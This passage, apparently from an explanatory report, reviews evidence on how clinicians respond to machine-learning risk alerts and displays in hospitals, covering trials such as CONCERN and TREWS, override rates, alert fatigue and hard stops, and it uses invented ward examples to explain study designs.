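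In the perioperative ORACLE trial at Washington University in St Louis, anaesthesia clinicians at a remote support centre reviewed surgical patients with or without machine-learning predictions, then estimated each patient's risk of death and kidney injury after the operation. Those who saw the predictions did not make measurably better estimates. A display can therefore fail because clinicians don't take in the prediction or, as with the oncologists in Parikh and colleagues' study, because they take it in but don't act on it.

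### The CoMET display

CoMET, short for Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories, draws each patient as a comet whose head marks the current risk and whose tail shows the recent past. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, set out the plan for a randomised trial at the University of Virginia. The software calculates risk from heart monitor signals and other data. (At least one of the authors is affiliated with AMP3D, the company behind CoMET.)

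In the trial, some beds had the display on and others had it off, and clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the display. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 randomised trials, rates the trial at high risk of bias because of these moves and because the analysis followed patients only until they changed beds.

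Both problems could make the display look worse than it was. Sicker patients are more likely to deteriorate in any bed, and a patient who left a display-off bed shortly before deteriorating would not count against the control group. The moves also suggest that clinicians thought the display was useful for their sickest patients, though this is only evidence of what clinicians preferred.

Yin and colleagues combined the CoMET results with comparable randomised evidence on other predictive models. The odds ratio for death was 1.22, where a figure below 1 would favour the models, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.61 to 2.31. For unplanned transfers to intensive care, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52). The average hospital stay was almost the same with and without a model, again with a wide interval. These results are compatible with substantial benefit, substantial harm or neither,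 so a hospital can't decide from them whether to install CoMET.

*Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* compares cardiac arrests before and after the display was introduced in a 24-bed children's intensive care unit at the same university, using records from January 2021 to June 2024. The software recalculated each child's risk every 15 minutes. The comparison is weaker evidence than even a flawed randomised trial, because staff, treatments and the mix of children can all change over three and a half years. Arrests are also rare enough in one small unit that a few extra or fewer can look like a trend.

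### Alerts that go to a named clinician

Warning a patient's own doctor reduced deaths in one large trial. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physician if the predicted risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The benefit was mainly in patients the software rated high risk, and high-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care.

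Physicians who received the warning could decide what to do, so the trial is evidence that an alert can work without a compulsory protocol. REVeAL-HF also warned doctors about a patient's risk of death, but they already knew the patient had heart failure. An abnormal ECG can point to a heart problem that nobody has looked for yet, which gives the doctor something to investigate that day.

Stanford combined an alert with a set routine for responding to it. In *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021) call the prediction model and the work processes around it an "AI-enabled work system". When a patient's score crossed the threshold, the nurse and the doctor both received the alert, and the hospital expected them to confer about the patient.

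Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, estimated the effect of alerts without randomising anyone. Patients who triggered an alert were sicker than those who didn't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose highest scores were just above the alert threshold with those whose highest scores were just below it. These patients are almost equally ill, but only those above the threshold trigger an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert is the likely reason.

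Suppose, in the invented ward, that an alert fires at 30% and lowers a patient's risk of deterioration by 10 percentage points.

| Highest predicted probability | Alert | Would deteriorate without alerts | Deteriorate with alerts in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% to under 28% | No | 27% | 27% |
| 28% to under 30% | No | 29% | 29% |
| 30% to under 32% | Yes | 31% | 21% |
| 32% to under 34% | Yes | 33% | 23% |

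The researcher sees only the last column. From the first two rows, she expects about 31% of patients just above the line to deteriorate, but only 21% do, so she estimates that the alert lowered the risk by 10 points. Comparing the second and third rows directly would give 8 points, because patients above the line are slightly sicker. Researchers fit a trend on each side of the line to account for this difference.

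Gallo and colleagues studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. Their main analysis included the 963 who were close enough to the threshold. For patients at the threshold, the alert was associated with a risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest that was 10.4 percentage points lower. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points.

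The method assumes that nothing else changes at the alert threshold. It would fail if another staff rule began at the same score, or if the alert itself affected which patients' highest scores fell just above the threshold. Gallo and colleagues found no jump in the patient characteristics they measured, which supports the assumption but can't rule out a jump in something they didn't measure. The estimate also applies only near the threshold. A patient far above it may look so ill that staff would have come without an alert.

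The choice of outcome is a bigger concern. If an alert has already brought the doctor to the bedside, the nurse has less reason to call the rapid response team, so calls could fall without patients doing any better. Transfers to intensive care are also ambiguous, since Yin and colleagues point out that they may fall because staff prevented deterioration or rise because staff recognised it sooner. A clear fall in deaths would have been more persuasive.

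### What a neighbouring score band can control for

In a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper, Nahass and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at hospitals using the Epic Deterioration Index, where a score of 60 triggered an automatic notification to staff. They compared outcomes before and after the notifications began, using patients with scores of 55 to 59 as a control group.

Patients in the lower band were nearly as sick but did not trigger the notification. If deaths fall in both bands, the likely cause is something that affected the whole hospital, such as better staffing or the end of a COVID-19 wave. A fall only among patients scoring 60 or above is better evidence that the notification helped. This comparison requires only that death rates in the two bands were heading in the same direction beforehand, even if one was higher.

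Even so, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes that affected only the sickest patients, such as a new intensive care policy. Staff may also treat patients in the lower band differently once notifications are introduced. They might watch a patient with a score of 58 more closely because she is just below the notification threshold, or less closely because nobody has been paged.

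Measuring patients more often can also produce an apparent benefit. Suppose 100 patients had peak scores of 55 to 59 before the notifications and 8 of them died, while another 100 had peak scores of 60 or more and 20 died. Nurses then start checking vital signs more often and catch brief peaks they used to miss, which moves 20 patients, 2 of whom will die, from the lower band to the upper one. Mortality falls from 8% to 7.5% in the lower band and from 20% to 18.3% in the upper band, even though the total number of deaths is still 28.

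| Highest recorded score | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|
| 55 to 59 | 8 of 100 (8.0%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| 60 or more | 20 of 100 (20.0%) | 22 of 120 (18.3%) |
| Both bands | 28 of 200 (14.0%) | 28 of 200 (14.0%) |

The death rate falls in both bands, and by more in the upper one, although the same 28 patients die. Researchers can check for this by looking at deaths across both bands combined and at whether the share of patients reaching a score of 60 changed when the notifications began.

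### Prompts for a specific task

Clinicians can act on an alert more easily if it specifies one action. In a 2020 trial at the University of Pennsylvania, Manz and colleagues used predicted mortality to prompt serious illness conversations, in which oncologists ask patients what matters to them and what care they would want. The clinics began using the system in random order (a stepped-wedge design).

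Each week, oncologists received an email that compared their rate of these conversations with their peers' and listed up to six of their high-risk patients. On the morning of an appointment, a text message reminded them to have the conversation, unless they had opted out. Oncologists had conversations at 15.2% of high-risk patients' visits when the system was in use and 3.6% when it was not.

This is a much larger change than Parikh and colleagues found with predictions alone, although their survey left little room for an increase. Unlike a bare prediction, the Pennsylvania system chose a few patients, named the task and sent the reminder on a day when the oncologist could act on it. It also compared oncologists with their peers, which gave them a social reason to comply.

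Because the trial tested the parts together, we can't tell how much the mortality model contributed. A reminder about every patient over 75 might also have raised the rate, although many of those patients would have had a good prognosis. A later analysis of the same trial found that, among patients who died, a smaller share had received cancer drugs close to the end of life (7.5% against 10.4%), but there was no significant change in hospice use.

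### Other systems that trigger a response

In a controlled study by Verma and colleagues, a Toronto hospital paired CHARTwatch deterioration alerts with a care pathway for high-risk patients. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes the study, which compared 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 admissions to specialty units without alerts. Charge nurses also used the risk information to assign patients to nurses, so an alert could change both how patients were treated and which nurse looked after them.

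Among general medicine patients who were not receiving palliative care, mortality fell from 2.1% before the system began to 1.6% afterwards (adjusted relative risk 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). On the specialty units, where staff had no alerts, it fell from 2.1% to 1.9% (0.89, 0.63 to 1.28). The fall was larger where staff had alerts, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

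Two Korean studies also report fewer cardiac arrests with alerts. The larger one, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, analysed 164,761 admissions at three hospitals that introduced an alert system at different times. After adjustment, ward cardiac arrests were 21% less common with the system and hospital deaths 15% less common. The staggered start makes one outside event less likely to explain the whole change, but the hospitals did not start in random order.

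*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared alerts that staff acted on with alerts that they didn't. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. Of those 1,409 patients, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest.

That comparison is biased in favour of responding. A patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert may not be reassessed in time, so she would probably be counted in the untreated group. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in the treated group and 31 in the untreated group. If ten of those 31 happened before staff could reasonably have come, removing those patients would lower the untreated group's rate to about 1.4%. Staff may also have responded more often on days when the ward was well staffed, and patients tend to do better on those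 days anyway.

Randomised evidence on triggered responses is less encouraging. Yin and colleagues pooled three trials of systems that combined simple rules, such as a cut-off on an early warning score, with a wider response to deterioration, and found an odds ratio of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.14) for cardiac arrest or resuscitation. A modest benefit is possible, but sending staff to the bedside doesn't reliably prevent arrests.

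### A passive display followed by fewer deaths

The strongest evidence that a display can work without summoning staff comes from CONCERN, an early warning system based on signs in nurses' records that a nurse is worried, such as unscheduled checks and comments. Staff saw a green, yellow or red mark in the patient list and could open another screen for details. The mark was passive, and staff did not have to take any particular action when its colour changed.

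*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains why the designers wanted such a display. Nurses used to put coloured paper at the front of a chart when a patient worried them, or circle a value in red, and the electronic record had no equally visible substitute. The designers also say that other staff rarely read nurses' comments in the record. The coloured mark was supposed to bring the nurse's concern to the whole team, particularly the doctors.

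Researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters, about half of them with CONCERN, so the difference amounts to roughly 120 deaths.

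The 35.6% reduction in Becker's report is an adjusted estimate for the risk of death at any given moment. The unadjusted percentages give a 42% reduction. Adjustment matters because the trial randomised 74 units rather than 60,893 individual patients, so chance could easily leave one group of units with sicker patients.

The first reports said that CONCERN shortened hospital stays by 11.2%, but Yin and colleagues give the corrected reduction as about 4%. Unexpected transfers to intensive care increased, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed them among the outcomes that the system aimed to reduce. This could be because doctors noticed deterioration earlier and moved patients in time to save them, but the researchers had predicted a decrease, so the explanation needs to be confirmed in another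 trial.

CONCERN's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a score must trigger a response. The information each score gave doctors may help explain the result. In MARS-ED, RISKINDEX used blood tests that the doctor could already see, whereas CONCERN's score reflected a worry that a nurse had acted on but that the doctor might not have known about. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* similarly describes the score as a way to make nurses' expert instincts visible to the care team.

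Clinicians could still respond to the display even though no response was compulsory. A doctor who sees a yellow mark can ask what is worrying the nurse, and the nurse can use the mark to support a request for the doctor to come. The trial measured the combined effect of the coloured mark, the model and these conversations, and it does not show that green, yellow and red worked better than a number would have.

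Relying on nurses' checks as data also creates a risk. On a short-staffed night, nurses may check every patient less often, which could lower the scores as if the nurses were less concerned. If a red mark leads nurses to check a patient more often, the extra checks could keep that patient's score high. A hospital could avoid both problems by copying the coloured column and using a different model, but it would lose the information that probably made CONCERN useful.

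### Format, workflow, staffing and model quality

The trials differ in too many ways for us to credit the format alone with the better results. The table compares them on the features most likely to matter.

| System | How the score reached staff | Next step | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-ED | Shown after the preliminary plan | Left to the doctor | 1 of 644 plans changed |
| REVeAL-HF | Alert in the record | Left to the doctor | No clear change in treatment or outcome |
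| ECG trial | Warning to the physician | Left to the physician | Fewer deaths |
| Stanford | Alert to nurse and doctor | Confer about the patient | Fewer escalations near the threshold |
| Pennsylvania | Email and text message | Hold a conversation | More conversations |
| CONCERN | Coloured mark in the patient list | Left to the team | Fewer deaths |

Deaths fell with both a passive coloured mark and a direct warning, but an alert in the record made no difference to patients with heart failure. None of these trials randomised clinicians to see the same prediction in different formats. If a hospital replaced a percentage with a red dot and at the same time began sending a nurse to every red patient, it could not tell whether the dot or the nurse caused any improvement.

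If ten people can see a red dot, each may assume that another is dealing with it, whereas a page to one nurse makes it clearer who should act. Yin and colleagues suggest that a system may fail when nobody knows who should act, or when the information arrives after clinicians have already recognised the problem. They caution that their review did not test workflow directly, so its importance is plausible but has not been measured.

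Sending a team to flagged patients adds skilled staff time as well as information. In the invented ward, if each visit takes 30 minutes, visiting the 126 yellow and red patients takes 63 hours. Some of the benefit might come from this extra attention, but visiting 126 patients at random would reach only about five of the 40 who deteriorate, instead of 30. A fair test of the model would therefore give both groups the same number of visits and use the model to choose which patients to visit in only one group.

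RISKINDEX shows that good discrimination is not enough to change care, but a poor model can still undermine a good response. In the Yale New Haven data, Edelson and colleagues found that the Epic Deterioration Index crossed its high-risk threshold a median of one hour before deterioration, compared with eight hours for NEWS and 11 for eCART. A nurse with one hour's notice can call for help sooner, but has little time to see whether fluids or antibiotics work before the patient needs intensive care. Raising the threshold to 60 can only delay the notification for a patient whose score is still rising.

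## How often do clinicians override alerts, and how often are they right?

Clinicians could ignore most of the alerts described in the last section. Software records each click, so a hospital can easily count how often staff override an alert. To tell whether a high rate reflects careless staff or bad alerts, somebody has to check which alerts deserved a response.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides |
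|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | The patient gets care she needs | The patient misses care she needs |
| Unsound advice | The patient gets needless care | The patient avoids needless care |

In the invented ward, 126 patients have a yellow or red alert, and the advice to respond is sound for 30 of them and unsound for 96. Suppose two teams each override 90 of these alerts. The first examines each patient before deciding, while the second is overworked and overrides more or less at random.

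| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, accepted | 27 | 9 |
| Sound, overridden | 3 | 21 |
| Unsound, accepted | 9 | 27 |
| Unsound, overridden | 87 | 69 |
| Override rate | 71% | 71% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 97% | 77% |

The two teams overrode alerts at the same rate, but the second team failed seven times as many patients who needed help. It overrode alerts without looking at the patients, yet 77% of its overrides were right because about that share of the alerts were false. A finding that most overrides were appropriate is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless the proportion is clearly higher than random overriding would produce.

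At a PPV of 24%, a team with perfect judgement would override 76% of these alerts, and at a PPV of 5% it would override 95%. An alert with a PPV of 24% can still justify a visit to the bedside, even if it doesn't justify a transfer to intensive care. If a nurse visits, finds the patient well and closes the alert, the software may record an override even though she used the alert sensibly.

### Medication alerts

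Most published override rates are for medication alerts, which appear when a clinician orders a drug. Most of these alerts are rule-based. The software checks the order against a database of allergies, doses and interactions, and shows an alert whenever it finds a match, without estimating how likely the patient is to be harmed. These override rates are therefore only a rough guide to how clinicians treat machine-learning alerts.

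Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then judged the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines. The table gives the lowest and highest results that the review lists for individual studies. (Some of the ranges in its abstract don't match these results.)

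| Alert type | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 91% | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% to 96% | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 74% to 97% | 12% to 88% |
| Older patients | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |

Clinicians were usually right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, so a hospital would do better to fix those alerts than to retrain its staff. Overrides of kidney alerts are more worrying, because most were inappropriate in three of the four studies that judged them. The ranges are wide partly because each study used its own criteria. Two reviewers in the same study usually agreed, but reviewers in another study might have judged the same override differently.

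Later studies also report high override rates. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts from 2019 to 2021 that the software classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2%. One combination of two kinds of anticoagulant caused half of the alerts.

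Two other studies found that few alerts needed action. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Doctors with perfect judgement would have overridden about 91% of those alerts, close to the rates that hospitals report. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs because physicians often overrode their alerts.

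Overriding alerts can put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in American primary care and judged 158 of them (32%) inappropriate. The most common danger was a sharp fall in blood pressure. About 60% of the clinicians had inappropriately overridden at least three alerts, so the problem was not limited to a few people.

Clinicians accept more alerts when the warning depends on something specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts from 2020 to 2024 about common painkillers, for patients who break down some of these drugs slowly because of their genes. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no earlier record of such a drug, but 40% for patients with one. They may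 have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again, which is sensible for immediate reactions but less so for harm that builds up over months.

### How clinicians answered TREWS

Few hospitals have published comparable figures for machine-learning alerts. The most detailed figures are for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitors patients at five Johns Hopkins hospitals for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. TREWS shows an icon in the patient list and does not interrupt anyone. A doctor or advanced practice provider can open the alert, see why it fired, and record whether they think the patient has sepsis now.

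*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed two years of clinicians' responses to sepsis alerts from TREWS. The system flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital encounters, including 82% of those that met the researchers' criteria for sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Two of the researchers and the university can receive revenue from a licence agreement with Bayesian Health, which one of the two founded.

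Subtracting the published totals from one another gives all four cases.

| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Met the criteria for sepsis | 5,388 | 2,215 |
| Did not meet them | 5,256 | 15,384 |

Clinicians dismissed 62% of the alerts they evaluated, and 87% of those dismissals were right by the researchers' criteria. Random dismissals would have been right 73% of the time, so the clinicians' judgement was better than chance. But they dismissed 29% of the alerts for patients who had sepsis, and about half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who didn't meet the criteria.

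These figures probably overstate how often clinicians were right to dismiss alerts. The criteria for sepsis depend partly on what doctors ordered, such as treatment for a suspected infection. A doctor who wrongly dismisses an alert may order less, which makes the patient less likely to meet the criteria. But some dismissals counted as wrong may have been right at the time, because the patient developed sepsis only later.

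Henry and colleagues studied wrong dismissals among 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians had evaluated within three hours and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts. After adjustment for other factors, a wrong dismissal was 46% more likely if the patient was severely ill overall, 28% more likely if key signs of sepsis were missing, and about 20% more likely in the evening or at night. Wrong dismissals were less common among emergency staff and among clinicians who had recently used the tool.

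The finding about missing signs makes early warnings hard to design, because an alert adds most when the doctor can't yet see the problem herself, which is also when she has least reason to believe it. One remedy is to delay the alert. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the designers of TREWS responded to clinicians' feedback by holding back each alert until there was a sign of organ dysfunction. That probably made the alerts easier to believe but gave clinicians somewhat less warning.

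After adjustment, the median wait for an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for patients whose doctors confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours than for other patients with sepsis. The comparison was not randomised, and doctors presumably confirm the obvious cases first, which they would also have treated faster without TREWS.

Other machine-learning alerts have been less well received. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. Henry and colleagues cite an external test in which that model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 2.4% of its alerts were correct. At that accuracy, even staff who judged every alert correctly would act on very few. In the Korean study of cardiac arrest alerts, staff reassessed or treated 48% of patients within 24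 hours. The three response rates measure different things (acknowledging an alert, recording an opinion, and changing care), so we can't use them to rank the systems.

### Does alert fatigue explain the overrides?

When clinicians receive too many alerts, they respond to them less, which is usually called *alert fatigue*. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two explanations. Clinicians may have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters (cognitive overload), or they may stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often (desensitisation). An overloaded doctor needs fewer useless alerts, while a desensitised one might respond to the same alert if it were redesigned.

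Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as those for vaccines or cancer screening, and about 1,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. For each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30% lower, for example 14% instead of 20%. It was a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Of six new reminders tracked from launch, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. It was for the flu vaccine, which many patients had probably had elsewhere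 by late in the season.

These results favour overload over desensitisation, but ignoring reminders could also lead to more repeats. If a doctor ignores a reminder, the reason for it remains, and the software may show it again at the next visit. A doctor who ignores many reminders would then see more repeats, even if repetition had no effect on her. When a reminder that a clinician had already overridden was repeated, clinicians overrode it 88% of the time, perhaps because of fatigue or because they had the same good reason as before.

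Other observational studies conflict on whether repeated alerts desensitise clinicians. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But they also cite a systematic review and a later study that found no relation between the number of alerts and the override rate. At Johns Hopkins, when there had been many TREWS alerts in the previous 24 hours, clinicians were 6% less likely to evaluate a new one promptly, but no more likely to dismiss a true one.

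If the number of alerts is the problem, removing some should make clinicians respond better to the rest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that tried this in 2014 by switching off all interaction alerts of intermediate severity and keeping the severe ones. The researchers compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

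| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug orders that raised an alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Clinicians accepted, all alerts | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Clinicians accepted, interaction alerts | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Clinicians accepted, allergy alerts | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Clinicians accepted, duplicate-drug alerts | 7.7% | 7.7% |

(The last three rows cover orders that raised only one alert.)

After the hospital removed intermediate-severity interaction alerts, the share of interaction alerts that clinicians accepted rose from 2.1% (398 of 19,217) to 3.9% (175 of 4,461). This may not reflect any change in their behaviour. Removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same rise if clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. The paper acknowledges that the two severities could not be separated in the earlier period. The other alert types are a better test because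 the hospital didn't change their rules. Clinicians did not accept more of those alerts.

The Baltimore system still raised an alert for about one order in six, so the cut may have been too small to reduce fatigue. Fatigue may also never have been the main reason for the overrides. A doctor who overrides an alert because she has learnt that it is nearly always wrong is being reasonable. Fatigue in the harmful sense means that false alerts make her worse at responding to true ones. Laboratory studies find that false alarms reduce people's responses, but researchers can't tell from a ward's override rate alone which explanation is right. They would have to vary the number of false alerts at random and count how many of the true ones clinicians acted on.

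Clinicians often blame false alarms, as *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* found in its review of their views on sepsis alerts. But some of those interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they felt little fatigue from useless alerts because they no longer relied on them. A hospital that asks staff how tired they are of alerts could therefore get reassuring answers about its worst ones.

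### Making an alert harder to ignore

A hospital can also make alerts more forceful by ranking them by severity, interrupting the clinician, or blocking the order. Clinicians then accept more of the advice, both sound and unsound, which moves patients from the override column of the four-case table to the accept column.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one divided its alerts into levels of severity. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians at that hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other.

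The difference is too large to dismiss, but the study compared only two hospitals and did not randomise anyone. A rate of 100% also suggests that the software may have prevented clinicians from going ahead. If so, the difference reflects that restriction more than whether clinicians understood the levels.

The newer study *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1.0%. It has a similar limitation, because the hospital gave different problems different alert levels, so some of the difference between levels comes from what the alerts were about. The reminders are still hard to defend, because only 517 of 52,146 stopped a prescription.

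Clinicians can miss alerts that don't interrupt them, as most participants did in the usability study described earlier. Yet clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts from TREWS, which used no pop-ups. The hospitals had trained staff, set up a routine for answering the alerts, and sent weekly reports on their use, so an icon without that support might not work as well elsewhere.

Interrupting people at the wrong moment can waste the alert. One clinician in the fatigue interviews described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and not wanting to update the patient's resuscitation status just then. An interruption makes most sense when the clinician is about to do what the alert warns against, such as placing a dangerous drug order, and can still change it. A rising risk of deterioration seldom coincides with anything the nurse is doing on the screen, so a pop-up may appear when she can't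 act on it.

A *hard stop* is an alert that prevents the clinician from continuing. Strom and colleagues tested an alert that was almost a hard stop in a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, published in 2010. The alert fired when a clinician ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to the hospitals' existing practice of having a pharmacist intervene. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

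| | Near-hard stop | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with a reported treatment delay | 4 | None reported |

The alert changed prescribing far more than most alerts do, but Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months. Four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately had received it late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin.

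The trial did not establish whether the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers didn't measure bleeding. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the near-hard stop changed about 85 orders, or roughly 21 for each delay. The alert was worthwhile on balance if more than one in 21 of those drug combinations would have injured the patient as badly as the delay did. The board still had good reason to stop the trial, because a quick route past the alert for urgent cases might have kept most of the benefit without the delays.

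Machine-learning risk alerts are poor candidates for hard stops. A deterioration alert with a PPV of 24% is a false alarm for most of the patients it flags, whereas a rule about two named drugs correctly identifies the combination every time it fires, even if the patient needs both.

### What override reasons record

Many systems make clinicians give a reason before they can override. A hospital may hope that this makes them think again, tells designers which alerts are faulty, or leaves a record in case the patient comes to harm. (A later section covers liability.)

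Many of the reasons clinicians enter for overriding an alert are promises to act later. In the 496 overrides from American primary care, they chose "will monitor as recommended" 44% of the time and "will adjust dose as recommended" 17% of the time. Alanazi and colleagues found that the same two reasons were the most common in Saudi Arabia, at 33% and 27%. These reasons are useful only if somebody checks whether the doctor later ordered the blood test or changed the dose. Otherwise, nobody can tell from the record whether the doctor intended to monitor the patient or just clicked the first item on the list.

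*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 firings of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease.

| Reason chosen | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Other | 81 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |

In all but the 81 "other" responses (11%), doctors said what they would do next rather than why they rejected the advice. The menu had no option for saying the advice was wrong. In some of the 98 free-text comments, doctors disagreed with the recommendation, explained that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, or said another physician was responsible for the decision. Those comments are more useful to a designer than the counts, because each points to something the designer could fix.

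Clinicians rarely write comments explaining their overrides when they have dozens of alerts to clear. In the American primary care study, they chose "other" for 98 overrides but explained only 18 of them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95%. For 37.7%, the records contained no reason. The staff's response is understandable, because the inpatient system produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

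None of these studies compared clinicians who had to give a reason with clinicians who didn't, so they can't show whether the requirement improves decisions. If each New York clinician had spent five seconds giving a reason for each of roughly 5,000 alerts and reminders a year, it would have taken about seven hours. That time would be well spent if the reasons prevented even a few serious errors, but not if nobody read them.

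A hospital could instead ask for reasons only on its few most dangerous alerts, or during a short trial of a new one, and have someone read the answers. One common reason is "Patient has already tolerated this combination", which the software could often check before the alert fires again. Some overrides point to a fault in the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that told physicians to verify a new patient's home medications but fired if they opened the task before the pharmacist had finished. Physicians had no better option than to override it, and a menu of clinical reasons would not have revealed why.

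## Which wording and explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

A hospital can reduce how often clinicians follow unsound advice by making all of its advice less persuasive, or by giving them information that helps them tell sound advice from unsound. In the invented ward, 30 of the 126 yellow and red alerts are sound and 96 are unsound. Suppose the hospital tries three versions of the alert.

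| Version | Sound alerts followed | Unsound alerts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording | 24 of 30 | 77 of 96 |
| Mild wording | 12 of 30 | 38 of 96 |
| Forceful wording with a useful explanation | 24 of 30 | 38 of 96 |

Mild wording halves the number of needless responses, but it also halves the number of patients who get help they need. The useful explanation reduces needless responses without reducing needed help. An experiment in which all the advice is wrong can't show this difference, so the best experiments include both right and wrong advice.

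### Flags and recommendations

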